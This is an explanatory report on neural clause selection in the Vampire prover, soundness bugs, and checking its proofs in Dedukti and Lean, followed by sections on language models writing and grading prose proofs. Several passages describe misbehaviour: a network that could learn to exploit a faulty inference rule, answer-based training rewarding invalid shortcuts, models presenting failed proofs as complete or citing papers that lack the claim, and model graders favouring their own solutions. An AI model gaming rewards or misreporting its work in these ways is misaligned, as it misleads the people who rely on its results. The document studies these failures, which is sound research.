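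Without an ordering, every activation produces more conclusions, and the passive set fills up faster with clauses that no proof needs. With the ordinary rules of age and weight, Vampire then loses more than a quarter of its solutions. The network leaves most of the additional clauses waiting. An ordering prevents a useless clause from being derived at all, whereas the network lets the prover derive it but never selects it, which has a similar effect on the search. Guidance thus limited the search in a way usually left to the design of the inference rules, and the weakened prover solved more problems than the ordinary default.

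The ordering still helped, adding 14.9 percentage points without a network and 9.0 points with one. Vampire must use time and memory on every clause it derives, including time to score it, but it uses none on clauses that an ordering rules out.

In theory, a prover without an ordering can have an advantage, because some formulas have short proofs in unrestricted resolution but only long ones in ordered resolution. The guided prover without an ordering was at first the only one to solve four TPTP problems, three about sets and one about ordinal numbers, and these seemed to be practical examples of that advantage. All four had a difficulty rating of 1 and an unknown status. A strategy with an ordinary ordering later solved them too.

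### Portfolios

Each result so far is for a single strategy, meaning one fixed configuration of Vampire. People who want as many proofs as possible run a portfolio, a set of strategies that take turns or run in parallel. A problem that one strategy can't solve may be easy for another, so a portfolio already solves many of the problems that a network would help a single strategy solve.

To measure the overlap, Chvalovský and colleagues first had a program choose five strategies for TPTP. It started from the default, changed one option at a time and kept the changes that led to more solved problems. It found each later strategy the same way, using only the problems that the earlier ones had not solved. They then trained a separate network for each of the five.

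| Strategy | Solved without network | Solved with network | Added to those above, without network | Added to those above, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,265 | 11,264 | 9,265 | 11,264 |
| 2 | 8,395 | 10,839 | 826 | 434 |
| 3 | 8,999 | 10,675 | 298 | 98 |
| 4 | 5,936 | 7,118 | 243 | 338 |
| 5 | 8,078 | 10,533 | 87 | 73 |
| All five | 10,719 | 12,207 | | |

The networks improved the individual strategies by 24% on average, but the five together by only 13.9%. Without networks, the other four strategies added 15.7% to what the first could solve, compared with 8.4% when all five used networks.

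Part of the reason is that the networks make the strategies more alike. Strategies often differ in how they select clauses, for instance in the ratio of age to weight, but guided Vampire ignores those settings because the network selects the clauses. Other differences remain. For example, strategy 4 is the only one of the five that discards axioms that seem irrelevant before starting the search. It solves the fewest problems on its own, but it added more solved problems with the networks than without them.

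The first strategy with its network also solved more problems than all five strategies without networks combined, in a fifth of the time. A user with only a few seconds therefore gains much more from a network than a user who can wait for every strategy to finish.

A single network trained on traces from all five strategies worked almost as well as five separate ones, bringing the total to 12,195.

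The researchers then looked for the limit of what Vampire can prove. A program repeatedly picked an unsolved problem, tried random strategies on it until one succeeded, tuned that strategy on the problem and ran it on the whole library. Two servers did this for 20 days, one with neural networks and one without.

The search without networks produced 569 strategies, which together solved 12,720 problems. The search with networks produced only 244 strategies, but they solved 13,195. Combined, the two sets solved 13,247 problems, 4.1% more than the strategies without networks solved alone, but only 52 more than the strategies with networks.

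A portfolio needs a schedule that fixes the order of the strategies and how long each one runs. Within about 12 seconds, the best schedule drawn from both pools solved 76.1% of TPTP and the best schedule without networks solved 67.8%, so the combined schedule solved 12.2% more problems. Within the same limit, the default strategy with its network solved 70.3% on its own, more than the whole schedule without networks. The combined schedule needed about half an hour on one processor core to reach its full coverage, roughly a fifth less time than the schedule without networks.

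The shrinking gain is to be expected when two methods solve many of the same problems. Hundreds of varied strategies will include one that happens to suit a problem, and a network finds many of those same proofs sooner. The problems that remain are hard for both methods. The portfolio figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers built the schedules, trained the networks and measured the results on the same TPTP problems.

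### Neural guidance in competition

The CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) is the yearly championship for automated provers. Vampire won every division in 2025 and 2026, but only the 2026 version included neural clause selection.

Sutcliffe's *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (2026) prints the developers' own descriptions of both versions. The entry for Vampire 5.0, the 2025 winner, lists rules based on age and weight and no neural network. The entry for Vampire 5.0.1 lists clause selection by graph and recursive neural networks first among the year's changes. The developers trained several networks on TPTP for the competition and tested them on problems held back from training. The networks did worse on those problems than on the training problems, but Vampire still did better with them than without them.

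Vampire had already won all eight divisions in 2025, according to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025), so it would be wrong to credit its 2026 victory to the networks. In the 2025 division for first-order theorems, Vampire 5.0 scored 455 out of 500 and E came second with 364, according to the results published by TPTP. An older version, Vampire 4.9, ran outside the ranking and solved 466. Vampire again won by a wide margin in 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026), but the description of the winning entry does not give the number of problems that the guided strategies solved.

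The portfolio experiments suggest that the networks' contribution was modest. In a log from the 2026 competition (TPTP, 2026), Vampire ran on seven processor cores with a limit of 180 seconds. That allows up to 21 minutes of computation per problem, much closer to the half-hour schedules, where networks added about 4%, than to the 12-second ones, where they added 12%.

The competition also did not test transfer, because all four divisions in 2026 took their problems from TPTP, the library on which the networks had trained. Sutcliffe takes precautions against entrants who tune their provers too closely to known problems. Up to half the problems in each category are new, from a release the entrants have not seen, and the organisers shuffle the formulas and reverse some of the equations. But new TPTP problems still tend to resemble old ones more than they resemble problems exported from Rocq.

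CSI_Enigma, a prover with some form of learned guidance, had also appeared in 2025. It is named after ENIGMA, and CASC's *Systems, Division lists, and Entrants* (2025) lists Jan Jakubův, one of ENIGMA's developers, as a member of its team. CSI_Enigma was unranked in the first-order division, where it solved 402 problems, more than E but fewer than either version of Vampire.

Vampire's main rivals in 2026 relied on choosing among strategies. According to CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), the developers of E had evaluated about 1,615 strategies and built 420 of them into the prover, which sorts each problem into a class and runs a schedule made for that class. A new version of Prover9 uses a small decision tree, trained on TPTP, to pick from 96 strategies, and iProver's schedule also comes from machine learning. None of the three descriptions mentions a neural network that selects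 clauses. Learning or experiment determines these provers' strategies before the search begins, and hand-written rules then select the clauses.

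## Checking the proofs that Vampire prints

A correctly programmed prover cannot reach a false result, whichever clauses it chooses, but real provers contain programming errors. Vampire had about 194,000 lines of C++ in 2017, when Reger and colleagues described how they test it. In their experience, adding a feature can very easily make the prover unsound, especially in code that seldom runs.

### Bugs in Vampire

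One bug came from an optimisation that at first seemed successful. It changed Skolemization, the step that replaces each ∃ with a new function symbol. Giving these symbols fewer arguments usually makes a problem easier, so Vampire tries to leave out variables that make no difference. In ∀x (∃y P(y, y) ∨ ∃z Q(x, z)), for example, y does not depend on x, so a constant, which takes no arguments, can replace it. The developers therefore gave each new symbol only the variables that occur in the part of the formula after its ∃.

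This rule can fail when one ∃ stands inside another. Reger and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a formula of the same form as "every person has a parent who also has a parent":

∀u ∃x (Parent(x, u) ∧ ∃y Parent(y, x))

Vampire first replaces x with f(u), which stands for some parent of u. It then comes to ∃y Parent(y, x). The variable u does not occur in this part, so the faulty version replaced y with a plain name, g. But x is now f(u), so y depends on u through x, and the replacement should have been g(u). The two versions produce these clauses:

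| Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|
| Parent(f(u), u) | Parent(f(u), u) |
| Parent(g(u), f(u)) | Parent(g, f(u)) |

The faulty second clause means that one individual, g, is a grandparent of everybody. With it, Vampire can "prove" that such an individual exists. The negated conjecture is that for every z there is somebody, h(z), who does not have z as a grandparent:

¬Parent(x, h(z)) ∨ ¬Parent(z, x)

Resolving the first literal with Parent(f(u), u) gives ¬Parent(z, f(h(z))). Vampire resolves this with the faulty clause Parent(g, f(u)) by replacing z with g and u with h(g), and gets the empty clause. With the correct clause, Parent(g(u), f(u)), z would have to be g(u) and u would have to be h(z), which is h(g(u)). Unification fails because u occurs inside the term that would replace it, so the false proof is impossible.

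The developers fixed the bug by making Vampire look for variables after it has applied the earlier replacements. They had been slow to notice the bug because they expected the change that introduced it to improve performance, and it did. But Vampire was often solving a slightly easier problem than the one in the input. They discovered this only when they read a proof while investigating something else.

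The wrong axiom about absolute values came from a missing negation. If x is at least 0, then the absolute value of −x is x, which as a clause is ¬(0 ≤ x) ∨ abs(−x) = x. Vampire instead added 0 ≤ x ∨ abs(−x) = x. For x = −1, this gives abs(1) = −1. Since abs(1) is also 1, Vampire could derive a contradiction from its own axioms, whatever the conjecture. The error went unnoticed for some time because few test problems used absolute values, and all that did were theorems. Vampire now checks that every proof uses at least one formula from the input.

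Other bugs had nothing to do with logic. The parser once read −t as t − (−t), which is 2t. In another case, Vampire reserved no memory for the empty clause in one of its data structures, and a later change to the program made it write there anyway. This usually overwrote other data, so Vampire gave wrong results in only some runs. Vampire also misused the external solver Z3, which may give any value to a division by zero.

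Unsoundness bugs have continued to appear. *Verified Vampire Proofs in λΠ-calculus Modulo* (Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda, 2025), a set of slides for a September 2025 workshop, dates the most recent one to 2 January 2025. That bug involved both higher-order logic, where variables can also stand for functions, and unification with abstraction, which lets two terms match provided that their differing parts are equal.

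The developers search for bugs by running Vampire with random settings on many problems. In 2017 they did about a million short runs a day. These runs test only a tiny part of what the program can do. Reger and colleagues calculate that if each setting had just two values and each run took one second, testing since the Earth formed would have covered about 0.0004% of the combinations.

Verifying the calculus would not have prevented the bugs from 2017. The abstract prover that *Ordered Resolution Prover* verifies in Isabelle starts from clauses, whereas the bugs were in the parser, the translation into clauses, the built-in axioms, the memory handling and the connection to Z3.

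### Proving each step again

Checking one proof is much easier than checking the whole program. Vampire prints a proof as a list of numbered formulas, and for each derived formula it gives the rule and the numbers of the premises. A checker does not depend on how Vampire found the proof, so it can ignore the network's scores and the millions of clauses that the proof does not use.

The simplest method is to turn each step into a small problem for another prover, with the premises as axioms and the conclusion as the conjecture. The shortest proof in the domino example gives three such problems:

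- P(f(a)) follows from P(a) and ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)).
- P(f(f(a))) follows from P(f(a)) and ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)).
- P(f(f(a))) and ¬P(f(f(a))) contradict each other.

Vampire can itself write these problems in TPTP format. They are usually easy, and the second prover can use any rules to solve them.

Reger and colleagues found two weaknesses in this method. The second prover sometimes fails to prove a sound step, and these false alarms take a long time to investigate. More seriously, the method cannot check Skolemization, because the Skolemized formula does not follow from the original. In the grandparent example, neither Parent(g(u), f(u)) nor Parent(g, f(u)) follows from the axiom, so the second prover would reject both the correct step and the faulty one.

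The method also applies only to proofs. If Vampire reports that a conjecture is not a theorem, a checker would have to confirm that every inference Vampire left out was redundant. These inferences typically outnumber the steps in a proof by a few orders of magnitude.

### Translating proofs for Dedukti

A stricter method gives the checker every detail of a step, so that it does not need to search. Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda (*Case Study*, 2025) extended Vampire to print its proofs for Dedukti, a proof checker with a small kernel designed for very large proofs.

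In this translation, a clause becomes a function that takes a value for each variable and a refutation of each literal, and returns a contradiction. This captures the meaning of "or", because a clause is false if all its literals are false. A refutation is also a function. A refutation of P(a) turns any proof of P(a) into a contradiction, and a refutation of ¬P(a) turns any refutation of P(a) into a contradiction.

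Take the first step of the domino proof. Clause 2, P(a), becomes a function C₂ that turns a refutation of P(a) into a contradiction. C₂ is therefore itself a refutation of ¬P(a). Clause 1, ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)), becomes a function C₁ that takes a value for x, a refutation of ¬P(x) and a refutation of P(f(x)). The new clause P(f(a)) has to turn any refutation r of P(f(a)) into a contradiction, and this function does so:

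D(r) = C₁(a, C₂, r)

Dedukti only has to check that each argument has the right type. The value for x is a, so the second argument must refute ¬P(a), as C₂ does, and the third must refute P(f(a)), as r does. If Vampire had used the wrong clause or the wrong value for x, the types would not match and Dedukti would reject the step.

Vampire does not normally keep all the information this requires. In the new mode, it records a few extra details for each inference, such as which literals it resolved, and works out the rest when it prints the proof. Equations caused a lot of trouble because Vampire treats a = b and b = a as the same and swaps the sides whenever convenient, while Dedukti treats them as different. Vampire therefore has to detect each swap and insert a short proof that it is allowed.

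Petković Komel and colleagues tested the translation on TPTP, leaving out satisfiable problems and those with arithmetic. With a limit of about 7 seconds, Vampire proved 7,839 problems in its ordinary mode and five fewer when it recorded the extra details. Dedukti accepted all the proofs, although one first needed a larger memory stack. Checking a proof took a median of 0.006 seconds and a mean of 0.881 seconds, but the slowest check took 43 minutes. Producing the proofs increased Vampire's running time by 24.5% on average, but almost a hundredfold for three problems about hardware. The largest proof filled nearly 2 gigabytes.

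Dedukti did not necessarily check every step behind these results. If Vampire cannot translate a step, it states that the conclusion follows from the premises and marks the claim "sorry". Dedukti then prints a warning and accepts the claim without proof. It accepted the conversion into clauses, including Skolemization, in this way, so this version would not have caught the 2017 bug either.

It also applied to the last step of proofs that use AVATAR, which splits clauses into independent parts. A SAT solver, a program for logic without variables or quantifiers, handles the combinations of these parts, and the proof ends when it reports a contradiction. By September 2025, the developers had added a translation for this step too and were repeating the experiment.

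### One step in Lean

In *Lean on Vampire Proofs*, Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) translated Vampire's proofs into the language of the proof assistant Lean, including the steps that convert the problem into clauses. Their example is a theorem about groups. A group has an associative operation, an identity element e, and an inverse for every element. The theorem says that if x·x = e for every x, then the group is commutative, meaning that x·y = y·x for all x and y.

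Vampire's proof leads to these three equations, which keep the numbers from its output:

- Step 22: x·(x·y) = y. By associativity, the left side is (x·x)·y, which is e·y and therefore y.
- Step 85: y·(x·y) = x. Since x·y has order two, x·(y·(x·y)) = e. Multiplying both sides by x on the left and using step 22 gives y·(x·y) = x·e. The right side is x, because x·e = x·(x·x) and step 22 reduces this to x.
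- Step 160: x·y = y·x.

Step 160 follows from steps 22 and 85 by superposition. Substituting y for x and x·y for y in step 22 gives y·(y·(x·y)) = x·y. By step 85, y·(x·y) equals x, so the equation becomes y·x = x·y.

Vampire prints each step as a separate Lean theorem. In slightly simplified notation, step 160 looks like this:

```
theorem step160
    (h85 : ∀ x y, y * (x * y) = x)
    (h22 : ∀ x y, x * (x * y) = y) :
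    ∀ x y, x * y = y * x := by
  intro x y
  have i85 := h85 x y
  have i22 := h22 y (x * y)
  grind
```

The two premises come first, followed by the conclusion. The lines that start with `have` replace the variables with the right terms, using the unifier that Vampire found. The remaining goal contains only fixed terms, and Lean's `grind` tactic, a program that builds proofs inside Lean, can finish it by replacing equals with equals. Lean's kernel checks the proof that `grind` builds, so an error in `grind` cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. At the end of the file, a final theorem combines all the steps to derive the conjecture from the axioms.

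Lean can also check Skolemization, because its logic is richer than first-order logic. It includes the theorem

(∀x ∃y p(x, y)) ↔ (∃f ∀x p(x, f(x))).

First-order logic cannot express "there exists a function f", so a resolution prover has to introduce a new symbol. In Lean, the existence of f follows from the original formula, and the rest of the proof can use f. The theorem supplies a function that takes x as an argument. It would not supply the plain name g in the grandparent example, because g would have to be a single individual who is right for every u.

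Vampire's usual Skolemization, which leaves out unnecessary variables, was hard to reproduce in Lean. Bodingbauer and colleagues therefore added an option that gives each new function all the variables in scope. This option is safe, but it avoids the kind of optimisation that went wrong in 2017, so the experiment provides little evidence about that part of the code.

### How many proofs Lean accepted

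Vampire attempted 17,603 TPTP problems, with a limit of roughly 5 to 10 seconds each. Lean then had 300 seconds to check each proof. Some problems were already in clause form, and Vampire had to translate the others into that form from general first-order formulas.

| Form of the problem | Proofs by Vampire | Accepted by Lean | Timeouts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 3,860 | 3,785 (98%) | 53 | 22 |
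| General formulas | 3,897 | 3,296 (85%) | 482 | 119 |

Most of the failures were timeouts on large files. Bodingbauer and colleagues attribute the errors to steps that are hard to reconstruct, rules their translation does not yet support, bugs in the implementation, and time limits on individual tactics, so a failed check does not mean that Vampire's proof is wrong. The translation has special methods for only a small fraction of Vampire's roughly 200 inference rules. For other steps, Lean calls Duper, a prover that produces proofs Lean can check.

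More time removes most of the failures. *Vampires can Lean into trust* (Bodingbauer, 2026), a thesis on the same project, reports that Lean accepted 99% of the proofs when Vampire had five times as much computation to search for each proof and Lean had 1,000 seconds to check it.

Lean's 85% on general formulas is at least as good as Dedukti's perfect score, because Dedukti accepted the translation into clauses without checking it. For a user who starts with ordinary formulas, an accepted Lean proof gives a stronger guarantee.

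### What the user still has to trust

| | Dedukti study | Lean study |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that must be correct | Dedukti | Lean's kernel and a checker for SAT proofs |
| Translation into clauses | Not checked | Checked |
| Last step of AVATAR proofs | Not checked | Checked |
| Arithmetic and higher-order logic | Not covered | Not covered |

In both cases, Vampire itself writes the axioms and the conjecture into the file that the checker reads. If its parser misreads the input, as it once did with the minus sign, the checker receives a correct proof of the wrong statement. The user therefore has to compare the printed formulas with the original ones. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) stresses the same point about proofs written by AI. With Dedukti, the user must also confirm that the file contains no extra axioms and no step marked "sorry".

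The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. He adds that only code that sends definitions straight to the kernel can trigger the bug, so an ordinary proof printed by Vampire is unlikely to do so by accident.

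Kumar's file also passed a week-out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but that version had a different one, and the file exploited both. The up-to-date version would have rejected the file, so using two independent checkers still helps, provided both are up to date.

Since then, Lean's developers have tried to find such bugs before anyone exploits them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists fixes for three soundness issues in the kernel that AI adversarial testing had found. The lean4lean project is trying to verify the kernel formally, but its consistency proof does not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the July bug, and its own implementation had copied that bug from the official kernel.

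### Soundness tests in competitions

According to Sutcliffe, CASC's organisers test provers for unsoundness before the competition by giving them some non-theorems. If a prover reports that one is a theorem, its developers must repair the prover by a deadline or withdraw it. In the division for non-theorems, the organisers test the provers with theorems instead.

After the competition, the organisers run every prover on the whole of TPTP. If they find that a prover is unsound before they publish the report, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the bug did not affect the competition. They have disqualified several provers over the years. SMT solvers, a related kind of prover, have a similar record. In their 2016 competition, wrong answers from three solvers led to 603 disagreements on 73 problems.

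Tests with non-theorems can miss a bug that affects only rare features. Vampire's wrong axiom about absolute values went unnoticed because none of the non-theorems in its test set used them. CASC also requires the provers to print proofs and checks their structure. For example, each step must list exactly the premises it used, and a proof by contradiction must end with a contradiction. This makes the proofs easier to check, but a proof with the right structure can still contain a false step.

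The first competition for proof checkers, ProoVer, took place alongside CASC on 27 July 2026. Under the announced rules (ProoVer, 2026), each checker received 100 proofs, of which 50 were valid and 50 were "evil", meaning they contained deliberate errors. The checker had 30 seconds to classify each proof as verified or failed, or to answer that it was uncertain. The evil proofs are needed because a program that accepts everything would get a perfect score on valid proofs alone.

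Under ProoVer's *Proof Structure*, a checker may pass an ordinary step to an outside prover, but only with the premises of that step. It may not use the prover to prove the whole conjecture again, since it could then accept a flawed proof just because the theorem is true. The checker itself must verify Skolemization, including that the new term depends on exactly the variables in scope. The faulty clause Parent(g, f(u)) would fail because g does not depend on u.

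According to TU Wien Informatics, the best proof checker was GAPT, which Fabian Achammer, Martin Riener and Stefan Hetzl developed at that university. The developers of VaLeaDate, another checker from TU Wien, report in FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) that it won the award for Most Valuable Benchmark Contributor. That name fits the format of ProoVer, in which participants contribute both correct and flawed proofs. TU Wien's announcement uses both that name and "Most Trustworthy Prover" for VaLeaDate's award. Neither announcement gives the number of flawed proofs the checkers caught.

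### Could a trained network exploit a bug?

If a prover already has a bug, training could teach the network that selects its clauses to exploit that bug.

If one inference rule is faulty and sometimes leads to a quick contradiction, every run that ends this way counts as a success. Suda's 2025 training method rewards each clause in the false proof. Every problem has equal influence on training, so a short false proof counts as much as a long correct one. Deepire's derivation network has a separate list of numbers for each inference rule, so it could learn to favor the clauses that the faulty rule produces. In the next round, Vampire would activate those clauses earlier and find more false proofs, and training on these would strengthen this bias.

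A network would probably learn to use a wrong axiom even more easily. The faulty axiom about absolute values could produce the same contradiction in every problem that included it, whatever the conjecture. Suda's 2021 network gave a separate label to each axiom that Vampire adds for arithmetic, so it could have recognised the clauses that lead to such a contradiction. In 2017, Vampire's developers had already described this axiom as a past bug.

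The usual measurements would not reveal the problem. Chvalovský and colleagues removed the non-theorems from TPTP before training, and the problems in the other three libraries come from theorems that people have already proved. When Vampire reports "theorem" on such a problem, the answer is the expected one even if the proof is wrong. The score would also rise on the test problems, which are theorems too. Developers missed the Skolemization bug in much the same way, though no learning was involved, because they mistook its effect for an improvement.

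This is an inference from how training works, and the experiments with ENIGMA and Deepire do not test it. Kumar's false disproof is related, since it was made with AI and exploited a bug in a proof system, but de Moura does not attribute the disproof to training on false proofs. Kumar thinks the model may have seen the public report of the bug in nanoda.

Checking each proof before adding it to the training data would prevent the network from learning from false proofs, as long as the checker covers the faulty step. The checks would add little time to training. In Suda's training, a round took about an hour on 128 processor cores and produced at most about 8,400 proofs. At Dedukti's mean of 0.881 seconds per proof, checking them all would take about two hours on one core, or about a minute on all 128. A time limit would be necessary to stop a few very large proofs from delaying the rest.

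Dedukti would still accept a faulty translation into clauses, at least in the version tested in 2025. The Lean method checks the translation too, but it is slower and accepts fewer proofs. In the 2026 experiment, keeping only the proofs it accepted would have left 91% of Vampire's proofs for training. Most of the lost proofs would be long ones, which take Lean more time to check, so the network would train on fewer examples of difficult searches.

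Researchers could also include known non-theorems in each round of training, much as CASC tests provers on non-theorems before a competition. If the guided prover "proved" one, the bug would be obvious. These problems would have to include arithmetic and other rare features, because a non-theorem can expose a faulty rule only if the prover applies that rule to it.

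## Language models that write proofs in ordinary prose

A proof printed by Vampire lists the rule and the premises behind every formula, so a checker can verify each step from what is printed. Language models can also write proofs the way mathematicians do, in sentences with some formulas. The model may skip a step, rely on an unstated assumption or cite a theorem from memory, so the reader has to work out what a sentence depends on before judging whether it follows.

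### Why false steps get in

A language model's tokens can spell out any statement, true or false, unlike the clauses in a prover's passive set. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Many programs cut off the least probable tokens, but this doesn't prevent plausible false steps, which consist of probable tokens. Most current models try out ideas and look for mistakes in a long draft before they answer. This removes many errors, but the model generates its checks in the same way as the proof, so they can be wrong too.

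Training can make false steps rarer, but training on final answers does so only indirectly. Developers like problems with a known numerical answer because a program can mark them. In the simplest version, they use the REINFORCE rule from the Deepire experiments, with a whole solution in place of a clause. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, and the log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens:

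log p(solution) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A right answer therefore raises the probability of every token in the solution, including those in a false step. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the solution gets the same reward as a valid one. This trick would soon lose reward on other problems, since it wrongly simplifies 26/63 to 2/3. But some invalid shortcuts usually give the right answer, such as checking a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues, and training can keep rewarding them.

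Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, often found this shortcut in proofs by models from early 2025. They found another effect of training on answers in the model QwQ, which worked out that all even numbers solve a certain problem but put only 2 in the box that training programs check for the final answer.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often a right answer comes with a bad proof. They had people judge the reasoning in solutions to competition problems whose final answers were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored similarly on answers alone. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

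### A false proof, and what a prover does with it

The next argument is a well-known student mistake. A relation R is symmetric if R(x, y) always implies R(y, x), and transitive if R(x, y) and R(y, z) together always imply R(x, z). The argument is supposed to show that every such relation is also reflexive, meaning that R(x, x) holds for every x:

> Let x be any element, and take y with R(x, y). By symmetry, R(y, x). By transitivity, R(x, y) and R(y, x) give R(x, x). Since x was arbitrary, R is reflexive.

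Each sentence could come from a correct proof, but the conclusion is false. Let R(x, y) mean that x and y play for the same team, and suppose that nobody plays for two teams. This relation is symmetric and transitive. But a person without a team is not related to anyone, including themselves. The wrong step is "take y with R(x, y)", because there may be no such y.

A resolution prover would start from three clauses, where c is an element for which reflexivity fails:

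1. ¬R(x, y) ∨ R(y, x)
2. ¬R(x, y) ∨ ¬R(y, z) ∨ R(x, z)
3. ¬R(c, c)

Resolving clauses 2 and 3 gives ¬R(c, y) ∨ ¬R(y, c). Resolving the second literal with clause 1 replaces it with another copy of the first, leaving ¬R(c, y). So c is related to nothing, which is the case the prose leaves out.

Finishing the refutation would require a clause R(c, t) for some term t, and no rule can produce one. Every input clause contains a negated literal. A resolution step removes a negated literal from one premise and an unnegated one from the other, so the second premise's negated literals carry over into the new clause. Merging identical literals always leaves one copy. Every derived clause therefore contains a negated literal, whereas R(c, t) and the empty clause contain none. A prover with only the plain resolution rule would keep combining clause 2 with itself into longer and longer clauses until it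 ran out of time.

The step "take y with R(x, y)" amounts to a fourth clause, R(x, g(x)), where g(x) is the chosen y. If somebody adds this clause to the input, the prover resolves it with ¬R(c, y) and gets the empty clause at once. The argument is a correct proof of a different theorem, which has the extra premise that everything is related to something. A prose proof can depend on such a premise even if it is never stated, but a prover can use it only if it is in the input.

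### Olympiad problems

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems for some of the best school students in the country. Petrov and colleagues tested 11 models on the 2025 problems, starting within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two experts independently marked each solution out of 7. All the graders had been on a national olympiad team or close to selection for one.

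The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Flawed logic was the most common fault. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. The models presented nearly all of these solutions as if they had solved the problem, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know that they have failed.

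These scores were soon out of date. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, the models that *MathArena* (2025) covers still scored below 40%. But *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems. That was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reports that its model scored 35 out of 42. The model wrote in ordinary prose, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access.

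Bieganowski and colleagues themselves marked solutions by six models to 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam, a contest for university students. Of the 576 solutions, they gave full marks to 46% and no marks to 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.7 out of 10, and most of its solutions were either completely right or completely wrong. The model averaged 7.2 on the real 2024 Putnam, which was harder.

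By 2026, olympiads had become too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5.5 reached 98% on that year's USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a later paper from the MathArena project. People marked the 2025 solutions, but Enterprise DNA reports that a jury of three language models marked the 2026 ones. Leading models achieved perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with published weights, scored 30 points, above the gold cutoff of 29, in a blind-marked test that the software company Cline describes in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. The run cost 12 cents.

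### Research problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, sets harder problems. Its contributors supply questions from their own research whose answers they have found but not yet published, so a model can't have seen the solutions. Anyone could take part in the first batch, in February 2026, and nobody formally marked the proofs. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the proofs were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

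The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems each had 24 hours for ten problems, all with known proofs of at most eight pages. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. One system found a new approach to a problem about a random version of the heat equation that impressed the referees, but no system made progress on a problem in metric geometry.

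The referees repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. In some proofs, a key claim was called "standard" or attributed to papers that did not contain it. One proof about weighted sums of random variables relied on a false lemma that supposedly followed from the literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. Another proof was aimed at the wrong answer from the start.

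The third batch, in October 2026, has the strongest results so far. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each solved two more than its counterpart had in June. Every problem was solved by at least one system, but a fifth system, based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in every proof.

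First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) introduced a penalty for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no proof. Its results chart shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some blank. Earlier models rarely admitted failure. Dekoninck and colleagues found an admission in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

First Proof's problems all have fairly short solutions that a person has already found. Success on open problems is harder to measure because developers announce their successes and not their failures, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. An OpenAI release from October 2026 is a partial exception. It consists of 722 papers on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the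 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.

### How reliable are human referees?

Expert readers are the standard check on a prose proof, but they make mistakes too. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 former olympiad contestants judged 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives p ≈ 5%.

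The true rate may be higher. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error in the proof. If both judges overlook the same subtle error, they agree, and the calculation counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

Partial credit makes it harder for graders to agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 correct USAMO solutions. Two experts marked the altered solutions out of 7. Their marks matched exactly on 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%.

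### Language models as graders

A second language model can read a proof in minutes, at little cost. Early model graders did poorly, mainly because they accepted bad arguments. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and had them re-mark the 2025 USAMO solutions. The table gives the average total score over the 11 models that wrote the solutions.

| Grader | Average total out of 42 |
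|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 |

o3-mini inflated the scores of its own solutions the most in relative terms. It gave them 19.5 points on average, about 22 times the experts' average of 0.9. The most accurate grader, o4-mini, favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, including its own.

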